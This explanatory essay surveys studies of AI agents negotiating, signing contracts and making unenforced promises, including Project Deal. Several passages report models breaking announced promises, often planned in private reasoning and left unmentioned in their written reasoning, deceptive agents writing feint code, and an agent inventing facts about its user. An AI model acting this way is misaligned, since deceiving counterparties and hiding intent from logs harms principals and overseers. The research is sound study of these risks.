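Game theory predicts what perfectly rational players would do with a binding contract, but AI agents make mistakes. They may propose terms that don't work, refuse good ones, or break a promise for no gain. Researchers have therefore tested how agents behave when they can sign contracts, when they can only make promises, and when they trade on someone's behalf.

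### Learning agents that can sign a contract

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn a higher numerical reward. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do. If all the others accept, the transfers happen automatically; otherwise, they play without a contract.

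In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If the agents agree that a defector pays the other agent 1.5, cooperating becomes the dominant strategy, as it did for the sensor firms when damages were large enough.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that when one agent proposes a contract and the others can veto it, a wide enough choice of contracts ensures that every equilibrium without empty threats produces the highest possible total reward. Jackson and Wilkie's result on side payments was less favorable, but their players could all make binding offers without anyone's consent. If two or more agents can propose contracts, the outcome may again be inefficient. A single proposer can also keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could charge the other agent 1 for signing. The proposer would end up with 0, and the other agent with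 −2, the same as without a contract.

The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In one of them, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract lets one agent pay another for each piece of waste it removes. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to the highest possible total reward at every group size. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training did badly, perhaps because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues then trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts before letting them learn to propose and accept contracts. With this change, the agents did at least as well in Cleanup as a single controller trained to run all of them. In a simple investment game, however, ordinary training worked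 better.

The researchers fixed the form of each contract, and the proposing agent chose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. The agents could not breach a contract, because it changed their rewards directly. The experiments therefore show that self-interested learners will sign a well-designed contract and respond to it, but not that they can write one.

### Language models that draft their own terms

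In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the contracts. Six models played four social dilemmas against one another and against copies of themselves, with instructions to maximize their own points. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Each player drafted a contract that set payments for particular actions, the players voted on the drafts, and then each decided whether to accept the winning draft.

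The researchers compared contracts with three other ways of supporting cooperation. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. With reputation, players change partners but see a record of each new partner's past moves. With mediation, players can let a third party decide for them by a rule everyone knows, such as cooperating only if all players have delegated their decisions. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

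| Mechanism | Average payoff | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of mechanism can support full cooperation between rational players, so the differences come from how the models used them. Contracts worked well partly because one good draft was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, 94% of drafts made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. Drafting was harder in a trust game where the two players have different roles. Claude's drafts succeeded 83% of the time,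 and the other models' drafts between 50% and 67%.

The weak results for reputation suggest that ratings may not keep agents honest in marketplaces. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. But they saw raw histories of moves, and a simple score might work better.

GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without any mechanism, doing so about half the time in most of the games. It also earned the least under contracts. The newer models nearly always defected without a mechanism, but most did well once they could sign contracts. If that pattern holds for later models, contracts will become more necessary and more effective.

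A higher total doesn't mean that every principal gains. In the public goods game, contracts raised the average payoff from 1.02 to 1.44, close to the 1.5 from full cooperation. But Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 that each player gets if everybody defects, while the small Qwen model averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied a lot between repetitions, so the exact figure is unreliable. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which would cost its principal money if it were spending on their behalf.

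Contracts were also the least helpful mechanism in an easier game, the stag hunt, in which nobody gains by defecting if the others cooperate. The average payoff was 4.33 out of 5 with contracts, compared with at least 4.71 with each of the other mechanisms and 3.67 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and the Qwen model still failed to coordinate reliably when they also had to consider a contract. Two firms that only need to agree on a delivery date might do better with a simple message than with a contract.

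### Contracts in code and contracts in English

The players in those games knew every possible outcome in advance. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the models must also plan a route. Two players cross a small board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching color for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. On some boards each player needs the other's chips, on others only one does, and on the rest neither does.

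Without a contract, a player can promise to pay for a partner's later step and then refuse. With a code contract, the players negotiate which squares they will cover for each other. A separate model turns their agreement into a structured record, both players approve it, and the game makes the transfers automatically. A natural-language contract has no such record, so the separate model rereads the negotiation before each move and decides whether the deal covers that move.

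Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Code contracts raised the average total score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a code contract, but only 46% with a contract written in ordinary language.

Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, an average of 1.3 per player, so vaguer promises do not explain why natural-language contracts did poorly. Each player needed two chips from the other, so the players still had to make some informal trades, and those with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many. When they turned down a trade, they nearly always gave the existing contract as a reason. Real contracts are incomplete too, and an agent that treats the written deal as the whole relationship may refuse the small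 favors that make the deal work.

On the boards where only one player needed help, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have demanded more than it gave, but the two players agreed to cover the same number of squares for each other in 49% of cases. Bargaining was tougher under another type of contract, which let players promise each other points for reaching the goal. A stronger player that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average, as Schelling would have expected.

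Wyse and colleagues used small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran most of them only once per board and contract type. They also punished breach severely. A player that couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero for the whole game, which a common-law court would probably call an unenforceable penalty.

Enforcement was automatic and free in all three studies. In practice it is neither, and a contract may not deter defection if victims often can't collect. None of the studies varied how often victims collect, so they probably overstate what an ordinary legal contract between two distant firms would achieve. They are better evidence about escrow and self-executing code.

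### Programs that the other side can read

Tennenholtz's program equilibrium needs no outside enforcement, but it requires agents that can read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do that. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string, so it was following the logic and not just guessing from labels. Models did worse on programs that use randomness.

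That is impressive but well short of what the theory assumes. An agent with the same error rate would misjudge about one program in eight, and the test covered only one very simple opponent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. After each of ten matches, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote code with feints and tried most often to exploit their opponents, but they did not earn substantially more than those opponents. This is mildly encouraging for commitments that the other side can read. But the same model wrote the programs on both sides, and a buyer's agent that is much weaker than the seller's might not spot deceptive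 code.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Most messages between agents will not be contracts. An agent may say it plans to order again next month, or that it will hold a price until Friday. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they are free to send and nobody enforces them. Cheap talk can't change the best move in a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever anyone has said.

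In the board game without contracts, players did not keep 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's step. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, a small model. Some of the players who didn't pay had run out of chips.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found a higher average in six one-shot games. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. The models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases. This time the Qwen model had the lowest rate, at 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, at 68%. How reliable a model looks can therefore depend heavily on the test.

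The 56.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents would break promises in business. The models did not choose their announcements, and the prompt told them to maximize their payoff. The researchers also tested every possible combination of announcements, including some that no sensible player would stick to. In one game, three fishermen lose everything if their total catch exceeds nine fish. If the others have announced two and three fish and the model has supposedly announced five, all three would lose everything by keeping their word.

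Models broke a promise 73% of the time when doing so would help the model without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when it would help the model at the group's expense.

Most models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were going back on an announcement. A seller that obtains the log of a buyer's agent may therefore find no sign of bad faith even when the agent has broken its word, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence that the agent acted in good faith.

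In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. Rates of broken announcements ranged from zero to nearly 100%, even though the setup was otherwise the same. Claude kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, while Llama broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when less than half full.

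In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were planned: the agent had already written privately that it would announce one move and make another. The model generated this plan as text, so the plan may not reveal what determined the choice. But if a principal's log contained such a plan from before a deal, it would be strong evidence that the agent's promise was false when made.

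A broken announcement isn't always harmful. In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. If they all order the cheap dish, each gets a payoff of 3, and if they all order the expensive one, each gets 2. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains, because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke about 97% or 98% of their announcements in this game. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and got almost 3 each. Someone comparing the two only by how often they broke promises would have missed this difference.

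Agents sometimes broke fewer announcements as they gained experience. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the diner game, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. In a public goods game, both GPT and Claude went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. GPT did not improve in the diner game, and in another game it broke more announcements as the rounds went on. A regular supplier may therefore learn to trust a buyer's agent, but a new supplier has no comparable evidence. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether messages make an agent's conduct steadier from round to round, and whether any such effect depends on what the messages say or only on the presence of text. Steadier conduct would make an agent easier to predict, but not necessarily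 more cooperative.

The results for mixed groups matter most for trade, because a buyer and a seller will often use agents from different companies. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as nonbinding. This mismatch gave some agents higher payoffs than others from the first round, and the gap lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the combination of models they plan to deploy. Contract law deals with a similar problem among people by distinguishing an offer from a statement of intention. A protocol could mark this difference explicitly, so that agents would not have to guess which messages are meant to bind.

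### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade employees' own belongings for money, which is a better test than a game played for points. Sixty-nine people in the company's San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100, took part in December 2025. In a short interview, they told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how it should bargain. Their agents then posted offers and negotiated in a workplace chat program, making 186 deals without human approval. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total and covered items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees then met to exchange the goods. In a survey, they rated the deals as close to fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

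Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and goods, and only one counted. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. This allowed a comparison of the two models on the same items.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
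| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Rated fairness of deals, from 1 to 7 | No difference (4.05 and 4.06) |

The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These estimates compare only completed deals, so part of the difference may come from Opus being better at finding good opportunities rather than at bargaining.

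The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Contract law barely addresses this problem, because a slightly bad price is not a mistake or a fraud, and a user who doesn't notice a loss won't complain or switch to a better agent.

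Some purchases were odd even when the price was fair. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, in a conversation about a day out with a dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home, which it seems to have made up while playing the part of its user. That did no harm, but if a seller's agent invented a fact about the goods, the buyer might be able to undo the contract for misrepresentation.

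The experiment is good evidence that agents can find partners and agree on terms without a fixed procedure. It is much weaker evidence that deals between strangers would hold. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending their employer's money, and would see each other again at work, so few had a reason to cheat or refuse delivery. Every agent also came from the same company, which sells the models it was comparing. Anthropic advises against deploying agents in the real world without any human approval. UETA has allowed two programs to form a contract since 1999, although it leaves many of the resulting disputes to other law. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it writes that legal frameworks for such transactions "simply don't exist yet".

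### Better instructions or a better model

The advantage of a stronger model is probably not limited to Claude. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had buyer and seller agents negotiate the prices of real consumer products. Anthropic describes its own results as similar to the paper's conclusions about model size.

It is less clear how much a user can gain by giving better instructions. Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard. Those who were selling got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices. After Anthropic accounted for that, hard bargaining had no significant effect on what sellers received, and it didn't lower what buyers paid. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect their agents' results.

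A competition run by MIT researchers put much more weight on the instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then conducted about 120,000 negotiations in several scenarios. The researchers concluded that established negotiation theory still applies to AI agents, but that dealings between two AI systems also need new theory. The two findings may be compatible, because a line such as "negotiate hard", given in a ten-minute interview, is a much weaker intervention than a prompt that somebody has tested and rewritten. Most shoppers will give the short instruction, so for them the choice of model probably matters more.

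Nobody in Project Deal was trying to exploit the other agents. Anthropic expects that real sellers might design their offers to attract agents' attention, or use prompt injection to make an agent act against its user. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market where researchers can study such behavior without risking anyone's money. Customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay. The researchers built it to measure how much customers gain overall, and how vulnerable agents are to manipulation and bias. Because they created the customers and businesses, they can check directly whether an agent bought what its customer needed, whereas Anthropic had to rely on a survey. But invented customers may be easier to serve than real ones, who often can't say exactly what they want.

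AI companies have since released much stronger models than any in these studies. The newer models may be better at drafting contracts and at exploiting weak opponents, so the older figures are an unreliable guide to either ability. The code for *CoopEval*, the board game and Magentic Marketplace is public, so anyone can repeat the tests with the agents people now use to shop.
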